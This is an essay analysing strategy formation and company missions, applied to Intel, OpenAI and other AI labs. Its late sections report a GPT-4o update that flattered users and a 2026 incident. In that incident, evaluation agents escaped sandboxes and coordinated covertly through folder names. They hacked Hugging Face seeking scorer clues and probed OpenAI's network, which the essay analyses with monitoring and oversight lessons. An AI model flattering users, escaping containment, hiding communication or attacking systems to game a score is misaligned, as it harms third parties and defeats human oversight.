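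Meanwhile, Intel's factories were shifting from memory to microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. The same manufacturing capacity could make either, and planners gave scarce capacity to whatever earned the most. As Japanese competitors forced memory prices down, that was increasingly microprocessors. Top management had not ordered the shift. Burgelman explained in a podcast interview, transcribed by Metacast, that memory's share of manufacturing shrank while its research budget stayed as large as that of microprocessors, because the memory engineers were still the best at making circuits smaller. Intel's leaders still called it a memory company, and Burgelman thought such a gap between what leaders said and what the factories made could not last.

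At the end of 1984, Intel's top management faced the question of whether to leave the DRAM business, and in 1985 it decided to leave (Burgelman 2005, *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision*). Earnings fell to one cent a share that year, and Intel lost $173 million in 1986. Rumelt, in *Intel's Fall From Grace*, treats the exit as a choice that the leaders talked through, made easier by a profitable and growing microprocessor business.

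Burgelman and Rumelt describe different parts of the same event. The shift of capacity was emergent, and the exit that confirmed it was deliberate. Intel's leaders had allowed the rule that sent capacity to the best earner, so this could be called a process strategy, but they do not seem to have foreseen where the rule would lead, and they were still funding memory research on the assumption that Intel would stay in memory. Because of that spending, the story is not a good example of logical incrementalism, although it otherwise fits, with years of small moves towards microprocessors, a growing consensus and then a formal commitment.

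### Evidence that separates guidance from hindsight

Anyone who knows the outcome can arrange the earlier steps so that they seem to lead to it. The steps that fit are then called the strategy, and the rest are called experiments or distractions, or left out. This has little to do with bad faith. *Opening up Decision Making* (Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues, 1995) repeats an earlier scholar's warning that retrospective interviews can suffer from tidy memories, a problem that weakens Quinn's interviews. Researchers add to the problem when they pick out the moment of choice and work backwards, which the paper compares to following a wave that has broken on the shore back into the ocean.

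Guidance is harder to tell from a pattern seen afterwards under logical incrementalism than under formal planning. A planner who misses a published target has visibly failed, but an executive with a broad goal can fit nearly any result to it and say, with some justification, that the goal became clearer along the way. An observer therefore needs evidence that could have shown that there was no guidance.

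The most obvious evidence that a strategy was deliberate is a document written before the outcome. A 1958 memo proposing to sell small motorcycles to Americans who had never ridden one would support BCG's account of Honda better than any interview from the 1980s. The document has to be specific, because a statement such as "we will lead in new markets" would fit any outcome. Budgets are often better evidence than memos, as at Intel, because people spend money on what they expect to happen, whatever they say publicly.

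Refused options can also be evidence of deliberate strategy, particularly when refusing hurt the company. A company that takes every profitable opportunity may have a direction or may just be following demand, and its record will look the same either way. Turning down an order worth half a year's sales is hard to explain as opportunism. The refusal still has to fit the direction the leaders claim to have had, since companies also refuse orders out of pride, fatigue or lack of stock.

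The most demanding evidence that a strategy guides decisions is a condition for stopping, stated in advance. Suppose a drug company announces that it will abandon a treatment if more than two patients in a hundred develop liver damage. If three do and the company carries on, everyone can see that the trial was not guiding the decision. Such a condition also helps with the puzzle in Quinn's account of whether executives take small steps to learn or to win people over, because a trial that no result could end is meant to persuade.

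None of this can prove that executives lacked a purpose. They may have had a clear direction and never written it down, and lawyers give them reasons not to. But the burden of proof is then on those who claim that they had a purpose.

### ChatGPT, from research preview to main business

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It had built the chatbot by further training a model from its existing GPT-3.5 series to hold a conversation. The company said at launch that it wanted users' feedback and hoped to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. A million people signed up within five days. That week Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that the company would have to charge for ChatGPT eventually because the computing costs were "eye-watering". OpenAI began selling a $20-a-month subscription in February 2023 and launched a version for businesses that August.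 By September 2024, according to the *New York Times*, it expected ChatGPT to bring in $2.7 billion of that year's $3.7 billion revenue.

The evidence from the time suggests that OpenAI released the preview without a firm plan to build a consumer business, though someone telling the story now could easily make it sound like the first step in one. OpenAI had intended for years to earn money from its models. It created a profit-making arm in 2019 and began selling software developers access to its models in 2020. But those plans do not mention a free chatbot that would become the main source of income, and OpenAI researchers told *MIT Technology Review* in early 2023 that the chatbot's popularity had surprised them. Altman's remark about costs suggests that he was working out a price after the customers had arrived. Nor did everyone in charge share the same intentions. Helen Toner, a director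 at the time, said in 2024 that the board had learned of the launch from Twitter.

OpenAI's launch announcement described ChatGPT as the latest step in its "iterative deployment" of AI systems, so releasing models in stages was already its stated practice before ChatGPT succeeded. That makes ChatGPT a fair example of what Mintzberg and Waters call a process strategy, because OpenAI's leaders had settled on a way of releasing models and the public's response turned one of the releases into a business.

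It is harder to establish whether OpenAI was also steering. The announcement listed the system's faults, such as plausible but wrong answers, but OpenAI named no finding that would have led it to end the preview. Its main commercial steps in 2023 don't settle the question either, since the subscription, the paid access for developers and the business version all followed demand. Turning down a profitable use because it led away from its research would be better evidence that OpenAI had a direction.

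### The dispute over GPT-2

The earlier release of GPT-2 is better documented, and people who were at OpenAI now disagree about what it meant. GPT-2 was a program that could continue a piece of text for several coherent paragraphs. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would not release the trained model because it feared malicious uses. It released a much smaller version instead, as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Larger versions followed in May and August. In November OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and explained that it had kept to its "original staged release plan" although others had by then released larger models.

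Critics at the time called the fears about GPT-2 overblown. Some suspected a publicity stunt, since OpenAI had demonstrated the model to selected news outlets while keeping it from researchers. In 2025 OpenAI partly agreed with the critics. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a company post on safety attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an outdated belief that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap. OpenAI reasoned that people who expect such a leap prepare for it by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It now expects gradual progress. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, who took part in the GPT-2 discussions, replied that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it. He wrote that none of the caution had rested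 on expecting a leap.

The 2019 documents support Brundage's account of the motive more than OpenAI's. In February, OpenAI cited the risk that GPT-2 would be misused and did not mention a leap to human-level AI. The documents also give OpenAI's account some support. In November the company hoped that its staged release would be a useful test case for developers of "future powerful models", so it was at least partly practising for later systems. But such practice makes sense whether stronger systems arrive suddenly or gradually.

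Brundage also wrote that OpenAI had shared lessons at each step, and OpenAI listed several in its six-month report of August 2019. More than five groups had told it that they had replicated GPT-2, and two outside teams had adopted staged releases. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis on how AI researchers share their work, Shevlane includes the undergraduate who reproduced the model among the episodes that tested the policy. Shevlane argues that staged release depends on coordination, because one company's delay achieves little if another lab publishes an equivalent model the next week.

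His phrase "100% consistent" goes too far. In February OpenAI had refused to release the full model, called its approach an experiment, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It set out staged release as a policy only in May, when it published the next larger version. The "original" plan of the November post therefore seems to have taken shape after the first step, much as Quinn would have predicted. GPT-2 also differs from OpenAI's usual iterative deployment, in which the company can change or withdraw a model after release, because the 2019 stages led up to publishing the model itself, which could not be withdrawn.

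Calling OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 excessive because of how things turned out is also hindsight, of the same kind that makes a lucky run of steps look like a strategy. OpenAI reported in November 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and people have had years since to notice how limited GPT-2 was, but neither fact was available that February. The decision may still have been right given what people knew then, even if the caution proved unnecessary. Brundage recalls that many security experts thanked the company for it.

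Brundage argued that the history matters because, if GPT-2 counts as a false alarm, OpenAI will "just keep shipping" unless people with concerns have "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* notes that learning from products already in use suits the company commercially. That gives outsiders a reason to be wary of the newer account, though Brundage has his own part in the older one to defend. OpenAI monitored for misuse between the stages, but it did not announce how much misuse would have led it to withhold the full model. Stating that threshold in 2019 would have helped to settle the matter.

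## Broad goals held loosely: strategic ambiguity in company missions

Quinn found that the executives he studied often had a direction for their company but chose not to announce it in detail. He gave their reasons in *Strategic Goals*, the 1977 article that began his series in MIT Sloan Management Review. Management scholars call this practice strategic ambiguity, which means stating a goal vaguely enough that people with different aims can support it. The missions of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all vague in this way.

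### Why Quinn's executives avoided precise goals

Quinn thought a precise goal tends to unite opponents who would otherwise stay scattered. Suppose the chief executive of the imaginary paper company announces that half of its sales will come from plastic film within five years. The mill managers, the paper salesmen and the union at the oldest plant, who until then had separate worries, now join forces against that target.

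He also thought that precise goals centralise decisions, so people lower down stop offering alternatives, much as Argyris had observed of decisions announced from the top. Precise goals also close off options early. If the film business does badly in the second year, the chief executive must either continue or publicly retreat.

A goal such as "we will be the packaging company that food makers trust" avoids this trouble, but it doesn't help a mill manager decide whether to order a new paper machine. The executives Quinn studied accepted that vagueness for a while because they meant to narrow the goal as evidence and support built up. A goal that is just as vague after ten years fits his account only if the company has narrowed it elsewhere, such as in its budgets.

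### Eisenberg's theory

In 1984 Eric Eisenberg, a scholar of organisational communication, challenged the usual advice that managers should be as clear as possible. He argued that clarity is neither the norm in organisations nor a sensible measure of how well they work, because people at work have several goals that often conflict. He claimed that deliberate vagueness is useful in three ways.

Strategic ambiguity promotes what Eisenberg called "unified diversity". When a hospital director promises to put patients first, surgeons can take this to mean more operating time and nurses can take it to mean more staff, and both can sincerely support it. Vagueness also makes change easier, since the director can later move money from surgery to clinics and keep the slogan. Finally, Eisenberg claimed that ambiguity "amplifies existing source attributions and preserves privileged positions". Listeners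 fill the gaps with what they already think of the speaker, so people who trust the director hear a noble aim and their trust continues. If the nurses complain, the director can deny having promised them more staff.

Unity and room to change can benefit a whole organisation, but deniability mainly benefits the speaker. Eisenberg's argument was also theoretical, and testing whether vague goals work this way required following one for several years.

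### A business school that wanted to be international

*Strategic ambiguity as a rhetorical resource for enabling multiple interests* (Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw, 2010) studies a British business school that had decided to become more "international" without settling what the word meant. The researchers conducted 34 interviews with members of the committee in charge, in three rounds between 2003 and 2005. They also observed meetings and visited the school every week.

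Each group interpreted the goal to suit itself. Senior academics took it to mean publishing in international journals, which they already did, so they saw no need to change. Junior academics liked what the school's reputation did for their careers but wanted to spend their time on their own research. Administrators wanted student exchanges, which would have enlarged their jobs. Senior managers wanted full accreditation from an international agency, which had withheld it partly because the teaching was not international enough. One participant admitted that "we haven't got a clue what it means to be an international school".

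The researchers found that people talked about the goal in four ways. They pushed their own group's meaning and ignored the rest, argued that other groups' meanings were worse, agreed in general terms that being international was good for everybody, or accepted one narrow meaning for the school's sake. Only the last produced joint action. With the agency due back in 2005, academics who had called the accreditation a distraction studied a "hymn sheet" of answers that the dean had sent round, and the school won its accreditation. People then turned to the next national assessment of research and began to use "international" to mean whatever would score well in it.

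The groups' views did not converge over the three years. The vague goal let them avoid a fight, but they acted together only when an outside body arrived with its own criteria and a date. The study covered one school, in a profession where managers can't simply give orders, and a company run by strong founders might force agreement sooner. The academics also used the vagueness to avoid extra work, which shows that it isn't only a tool for leaders.

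*Shaping Strategic Action Through the Rhetorical Construction and Exploitation of Ambiguity*, a later paper on a business school's internationalisation, distinguishes between ambiguity that protects a group's interests, ambiguity that invites people to take part, and ambiguity that helps them adapt. *The Double Edge of Ambiguity in Strategic Planning* found that a vague plan at a cultural organisation helped at first, because members could pursue their own versions of it. Members can keep doing this only while there is money for every version.

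### How OpenAI's mission changed

OpenAI has stated its mission in public posts and, because its parent is a charity, in filings to the American tax authorities. The wording has not always matched.

| Period | Document | Mission |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Application for tax exemption | To develop digital intelligence in whatever way is "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" |
| 2018 | Charter | To ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity" |
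| 2022 and 2023 | Tax returns | To build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| 2024 | Tax return, released in November 2025 | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |
| April and June 2026 | Posts on OpenAI's website | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

The latest change to OpenAI's mission was the removal of the word "safely", which Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. Fortune (2026) reported concerns that the company would now put less weight on safety as it sought profit. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that the form matters more than a slogan would because the tax authorities can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission.

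The deletion of "safely" is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI was copying the mission it had stated publicly in its Charter since 2018. However, the next sentence in the Charter mentions building "safe and beneficial AGI", and the tax return has nothing similar. The deletion of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" seems more important. Outsiders could check that condition, and a company with investors expecting a return could no longer claim to meet it.

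The Charter also made a conditional promise, which is rare in mission statements. If another project that shared OpenAI's values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI expected to work out the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It also said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

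Neither 2026 post repeats the promise to stop and assist. In April, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) listed five principles, including resisting the concentration of power "in the hands of the few". Another was "adaptability", under which OpenAI must be ready to change its positions as it learns, and may sometimes have to give users less freedom for the sake of society's resilience. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) set three goals for what it called the company's third phase: to build an automated AI researcher, speed up the economy and "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". Altman and Pachocki thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, and they wanted an international body that could slow frontier development "when needed".

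This is partly what Quinn would have expected. The mission stayed broad while the company narrowed its working goals as it learned what it could build and sell. But its promise of restraint became less specific over the same period. In 2018, when OpenAI had almost nothing to sell, it attached a rough number to that promise. By June 2026 it had set a tentative date for automated research and had no stated trigger for slowing down.

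### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The other two missions are hard to tell apart from OpenAI's. Lévesque (2026) compares them in *Public Good or Private Gain?*. Google DeepMind's is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", and Anthropic's, in its certificate of incorporation, is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Their legal weight differs because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, while Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary profit-making company.

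Anthropic's purpose leaves a lot open even in legal form. The prospectus it wrote for investors before listing uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). It also warns that the company may not achieve that purpose. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when public benefit "becomes costly". The same report mentions firmer promises, such as the founders' commitment to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Anyone can eventually check whether they keep that promise, but it concerns their money and has no bearing on how they build AI.

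### Phrases that permit opposite decisions

OpenAI could sincerely cite its mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", as a reason to withhold a model or to give it to everyone. In 2019 it held back the full GPT-2 because it feared that people would misuse it. In April 2026 Altman said that worry had been misplaced and described the company's goal as putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible".

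The term "AGI" is just as elastic. OpenAI's Charter defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and treated it as a single momentous event that might require rivals to stop racing. By June 2026 OpenAI was also describing it as something every person on Earth could own. The Charter's definition leaves room to argue over whether AGI is close enough to give a company reason to stop racing or far enough away that it can keep competing. OpenAI accepted a stricter procedure where money depended on the term. Its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, its largest outside shareholder, required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

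The words "safe" and "responsibly" can support speeding up or slowing down. Altman and Pachocki argue that researchers will need AI systems working alongside them to make enough progress on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, so an automated researcher is partly a safety measure. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research on its successors is also a safety measure. Google published principles in 2018 that ruled out building AI for weapons and dropped that pledge in 2025, and "responsibly" would have fit its policy in either year.

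These phrases still rule some things out. For example, OpenAI could not openly aim to keep AGI for its shareholders. But most of what the phrases exclude is conduct no company would announce anyway.

### OpenAI's change of corporate structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, and in December 2024 it proposed a structure in which the non-profit would no longer control the business. After objections and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it kept the non-profit in charge and, in October 2025, turned the business into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI could say every step served its mission, since AGI cannot benefit anyone until somebody has paid to build it, and critics could cite the same mission against every step, arguing that a charity for all of humanity should not make a few people rich.

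The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year-and-a-half investigation that won concessions from OpenAI, including that "safety will be prioritized". Some terms were much more exact. According to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaigning website, the OpenAI Foundation had a year to appoint a director who did not also sit on the company's board. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, which brought the number of such directors to two out of eleven. The campaigners complain that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not its intent.

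They may be right that a company can meet precise terms to the letter without serving their purpose. Still, everyone can agree that the Foundation appointed the director on time, while the question of whether it has prioritised safety can't be settled in the same way. As at the business school, an outside body with a deadline turned a vague goal into a definite action.

### Musk's lawsuit over the founding purpose

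Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He later sued the company, Altman and Greg Brockman for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, accusing them of "stealing a charity". He also sued Microsoft for helping them. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026, and the jury could have considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its purpose.

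On 18 May the nine jurors found, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and they "did not rule on the merits" (Fortune, 2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The claim against Microsoft depended on the charity claim, so it failed as well. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jurors also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business.

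Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal. "The only question is WHEN they did it!" he wrote, in a post quoted in International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jury found that any harm to him had come before the cut-offs for his three claims, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022.

The verdict provides little direct evidence about strategic ambiguity, since the jury was applying a time limit. But a vague purpose and gradual change together make such a limit hard to meet. If OpenAI's founders had promised never to take an outside investor, the breach would have had an obvious date in 2019, whereas a breach of a promise to benefit humanity is hard to date. Each step may look harmless or debatable when the company takes it, and by the time a critic is sure of the pattern, the early steps may be too old to contest in court.

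The founders' history also weakens the idea that they shared a clear purpose. International Business Times reports that in early 2018 Musk proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary of OpenAI or folding the organisation into Tesla, and that his co-founders refused. They all supported AI for humanity's benefit but disagreed about what kind of company to build and who should run it. Eisenberg's concept of unified diversity describes this well, though the unity lasted only until they had to decide who would control the money.

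California has since sued OpenAI on narrower grounds, filing a case in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack under its laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) also names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, yet learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The court has not yet ruled, but logs and witnesses could disprove the claim of constant oversight.

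### What vagueness gains and what it costs

The best argument for a loose mission is that a precise one would probably have been wrong. In 2015 OpenAI strongly encouraged its researchers to publish their work. If it had made publication its mission, it would later have had to choose between abandoning that mission and publishing dangerous methods. Instead, it could warn in its 2018 Charter that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. The loose mission let the company become more careful as well as more commercial.

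Vague wording also has to satisfy several audiences at once. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026. When OpenAI restated its aims that same month, investors could read "personal AGI" as a vast market, and people worried about concentrated power could read it as a promise to share. Agreement on wording may not hold such a coalition together, though. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and then gave their new company nearly the same mission.

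This ambiguity makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has given up its purpose. Lévesque argues that the leading companies all end up resolving any tension in favour of financial interest. That is too strong, given OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's delay in November, both of which involved some sacrifice. But the missions fit her view and its opposite equally well, so they can't help decide between them. They are also poor guides to future conduct. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) closely read the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own beyond letting in outside evaluators. Five weeks later, Anthropic delayed its next model on its own, with its Company Purpose unchanged.

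A company could keep a broad purpose and attach a few fixed conditions to it, as OpenAI did with its promise to stop and assist. Such conditions are the easiest part to drop or rewrite quietly, and the companies' safety frameworks have the same problem. In April 2026, Altman promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", and outsiders can check whether he keeps that promise. Two months earlier, the public had learned that "safely" was missing from OpenAI's mission statement from a professor who read the tax return.

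## Iterative deployment as strategy by staged commitment

Missions this broad leave most decisions open, so any evidence that a frontier AI developer is steering has to come from how it takes each step. OpenAI proceeds by iterative deployment, which it defends mainly in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) and *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025).

### The argument and its counterparts in Quinn

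OpenAI did not write the argument out as a list, but it rests on five premises, and each resembles something in Quinn's process.

- Use reveals what tests miss. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made "planning in a vacuum very difficult". Quinn's managers took small steps partly to get facts that no forecast would have contained.
- Harms appear first at small scale. OpenAI releases less powerful versions first so that it will rarely have only "one shot to get it right". Quinn's equivalent is the partial solution, as when the imaginary paper company buys a small film producer before it gives up any paper mills.
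- Harms can be corrected. OpenAI relies on quick feedback from users and frequent changes. Quinn's managers could back out of a failed branch and try another.
- Lessons carry over to the next model. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. In Quinn's account, a company can make a very large commitment in the end because smaller ones have prepared the way.
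- Society gains time to adapt. People get used to the technology, and governments can regulate it while the stakes are fairly low. Quinn's executives also let customers and officials react to one step before they took the next, and used the interval to build support.

The last premise is ambiguous in the same way as Quinn's slow persuasion of a workforce. Time to adapt might let the public reject a technology, or it might only let people get used to one that is coming anyway. In the 2023 post, OpenAI ruled out stopping AI development forever as neither possible nor desirable, and asked how to get it right. It can therefore learn from its steps how to build AGI safely, and perhaps how fast, but the steps are not designed to help it decide whether to build AGI at all. Quinn's executives were less firmly committed to their goals.

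OpenAI wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, in which case it would "significantly change" its plans, but it did not say what finding would count as such a shift. Its later post, *AI progress and recommendations*, added that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. This limits iterative deployment, though the limit was distant at the time.

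The claim OpenAI hedges most is that lessons carry over from earlier models. It describes these lessons as useful but "not definitive for future systems". It also ties the claim to a forecast that AI will improve steadily, and says its caution over GPT-2 made sense only if progress came in sudden leaps. But even if ability improves steadily, harm could rise suddenly once a system becomes capable enough to do something dangerous.

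The evidence for iterative deployment is also limited. OpenAI wrote in its safety framework, the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, that its confidence in releasing models had so far come from the models' own limitations, because even without safeguards they could not cause severe harm in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore corrected its mistakes without disaster during years when its models could not have caused one of that kind, and this record is much stronger evidence for the method with weak models than with strong ones.

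### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the model endorsed even delusions and destructive ideas.

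A week later OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Part of a model's training rewards answers that score well on several signals, such as correctness and safety. For this update OpenAI had added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

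Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, although none of them measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday, and staff monitored how people used the model over the weekend. By Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. They had withdrawn the update roughly five days after its release began.

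So OpenAI could correct the problem quickly, as it had argued it could, but it could not undo the effects of the advice. Tuesday's correction did not help anyone who had quit a job that weekend with the model's encouragement.

The idea that harms appear first at small scale held up less well. OpenAI ran a small trial first, but it was misleading because it measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like being flattered. The fault became plain only after the update had gone to everyone, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Expert testers had already noticed something, so public use was not the only way to find the fault. A pilot gives a company better information, as Quinn hoped, only if it measures what might go wrong.

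OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions, and to test for sycophancy before each release. It also promised to announce subtle updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the change to be minor, and it concluded afterwards that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". This complicates any strategy of small steps, because the company cannot always tell beforehand which steps are small.

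### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began while OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well an AI agent can hack. In each task, the agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with some of its usual safeguards off, to find out what its models could do at full strength. It kept the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access. But the agents could fetch software packages from a shared store called Artifactory, and they got out through that.

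METR, which evaluates what AI models can do, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with the safety organisation Redwood Research. It reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found one another by creating folders in the store with messages in the folder names. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used previously unknown software flaws and login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and download four private code repositories.

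METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the automatic scorer. Some of the 898 tasks were impossible, and 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags by reverse-engineering, but their written reasoning assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results. Some agents refused to take part, while others noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and carried on.

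OpenAI had several chances to stop it. The dates below come from its technical report.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left notes for one another in the store during training, then reached the internet through it | One internal team noticed some of this activity |
| 26 and 27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
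| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff took it offline, revoked credentials, blocked the known routes and resumed testing |
| 8 to 13 July | Built a new message board, got back online and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 16 and 17 July | Continued to probe OpenAI's own network | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer after it disclosed a break-in |
| 19 to 21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert, linked it to Hugging Face and disclosed its involvement |

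California's complaint alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI's account differs slightly. It says its staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files the agents had saved, asked Hugging Face about them, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after a break-in there. In both accounts, OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it ended.

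Small harms came before the large one in this case, as iterative deployment assumes, and people inside OpenAI saw some of them. But in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant, although a team had seen agents using it in late May. Those leaders decided to restart the tests without this information. The executives Quinn studied used personal contacts to get information that would otherwise have been filtered out before it reached them.

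The repair in early July was also incomplete. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents found others the next day. The agents that rebuilt the message board had gone through training while the first board existed, and OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing its systems had increased during a training run that contributed to the model. Training had reinforced this behavior, which carried over from one stage to the next.

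In its defence, OpenAI says that the prompts and software surrounding its models in ChatGPT, which it had not applied in the test, can reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also calculated that its present monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Both claims are plausible, and the first would mean that the public was getting a safer system than the testers were. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors before making that calculation, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the figures.

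Outsiders checked only part of OpenAI's account. Three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at the company and had to use AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", to read the enormous transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, although they wrote that they had noted any important gaps. Their remit did not cover what happened in May, how OpenAI responded or whether its remedies would work. The number of agents and their motives therefore have independent support, but the account of missed warnings rests on OpenAI's word. Since that account embarrasses the company, what it includes is probably reliable, though it may be incomplete.

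### The pauses of August and September 2026

Even a model that has never left the company can be hard to withdraw completely. OpenAI's first response to the attack was to shut down all work with the family of models behind it. It reported by 23 July that it had done so, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more copy.

OpenAI also paused any research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, then resumed them one by one. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, its next flagship model, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability in its safety framework, and it slowed the release to do more safety work. Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

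OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the company's latest models intended for release. When it was published, the largest planned run of this kind was still on hold while staff ran smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. Running small trials before the largest commitment resembles the process Quinn described, although here a crisis prompted it.

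People read the pause differently. Dupré's *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (2026) called it an indefinite halt, which overstates it, since the pause had a stated length and some research continued. The article also quoted OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, as saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, welcomed the pause and argued that the point is for companies to take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. The article added that, given market pressure, nothing guarantees they will.

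One change came closer to setting a condition in advance, the kind of evidence missing from OpenAI's earlier releases. When the monitoring system raises its most serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, though outsiders cannot see whether they do.

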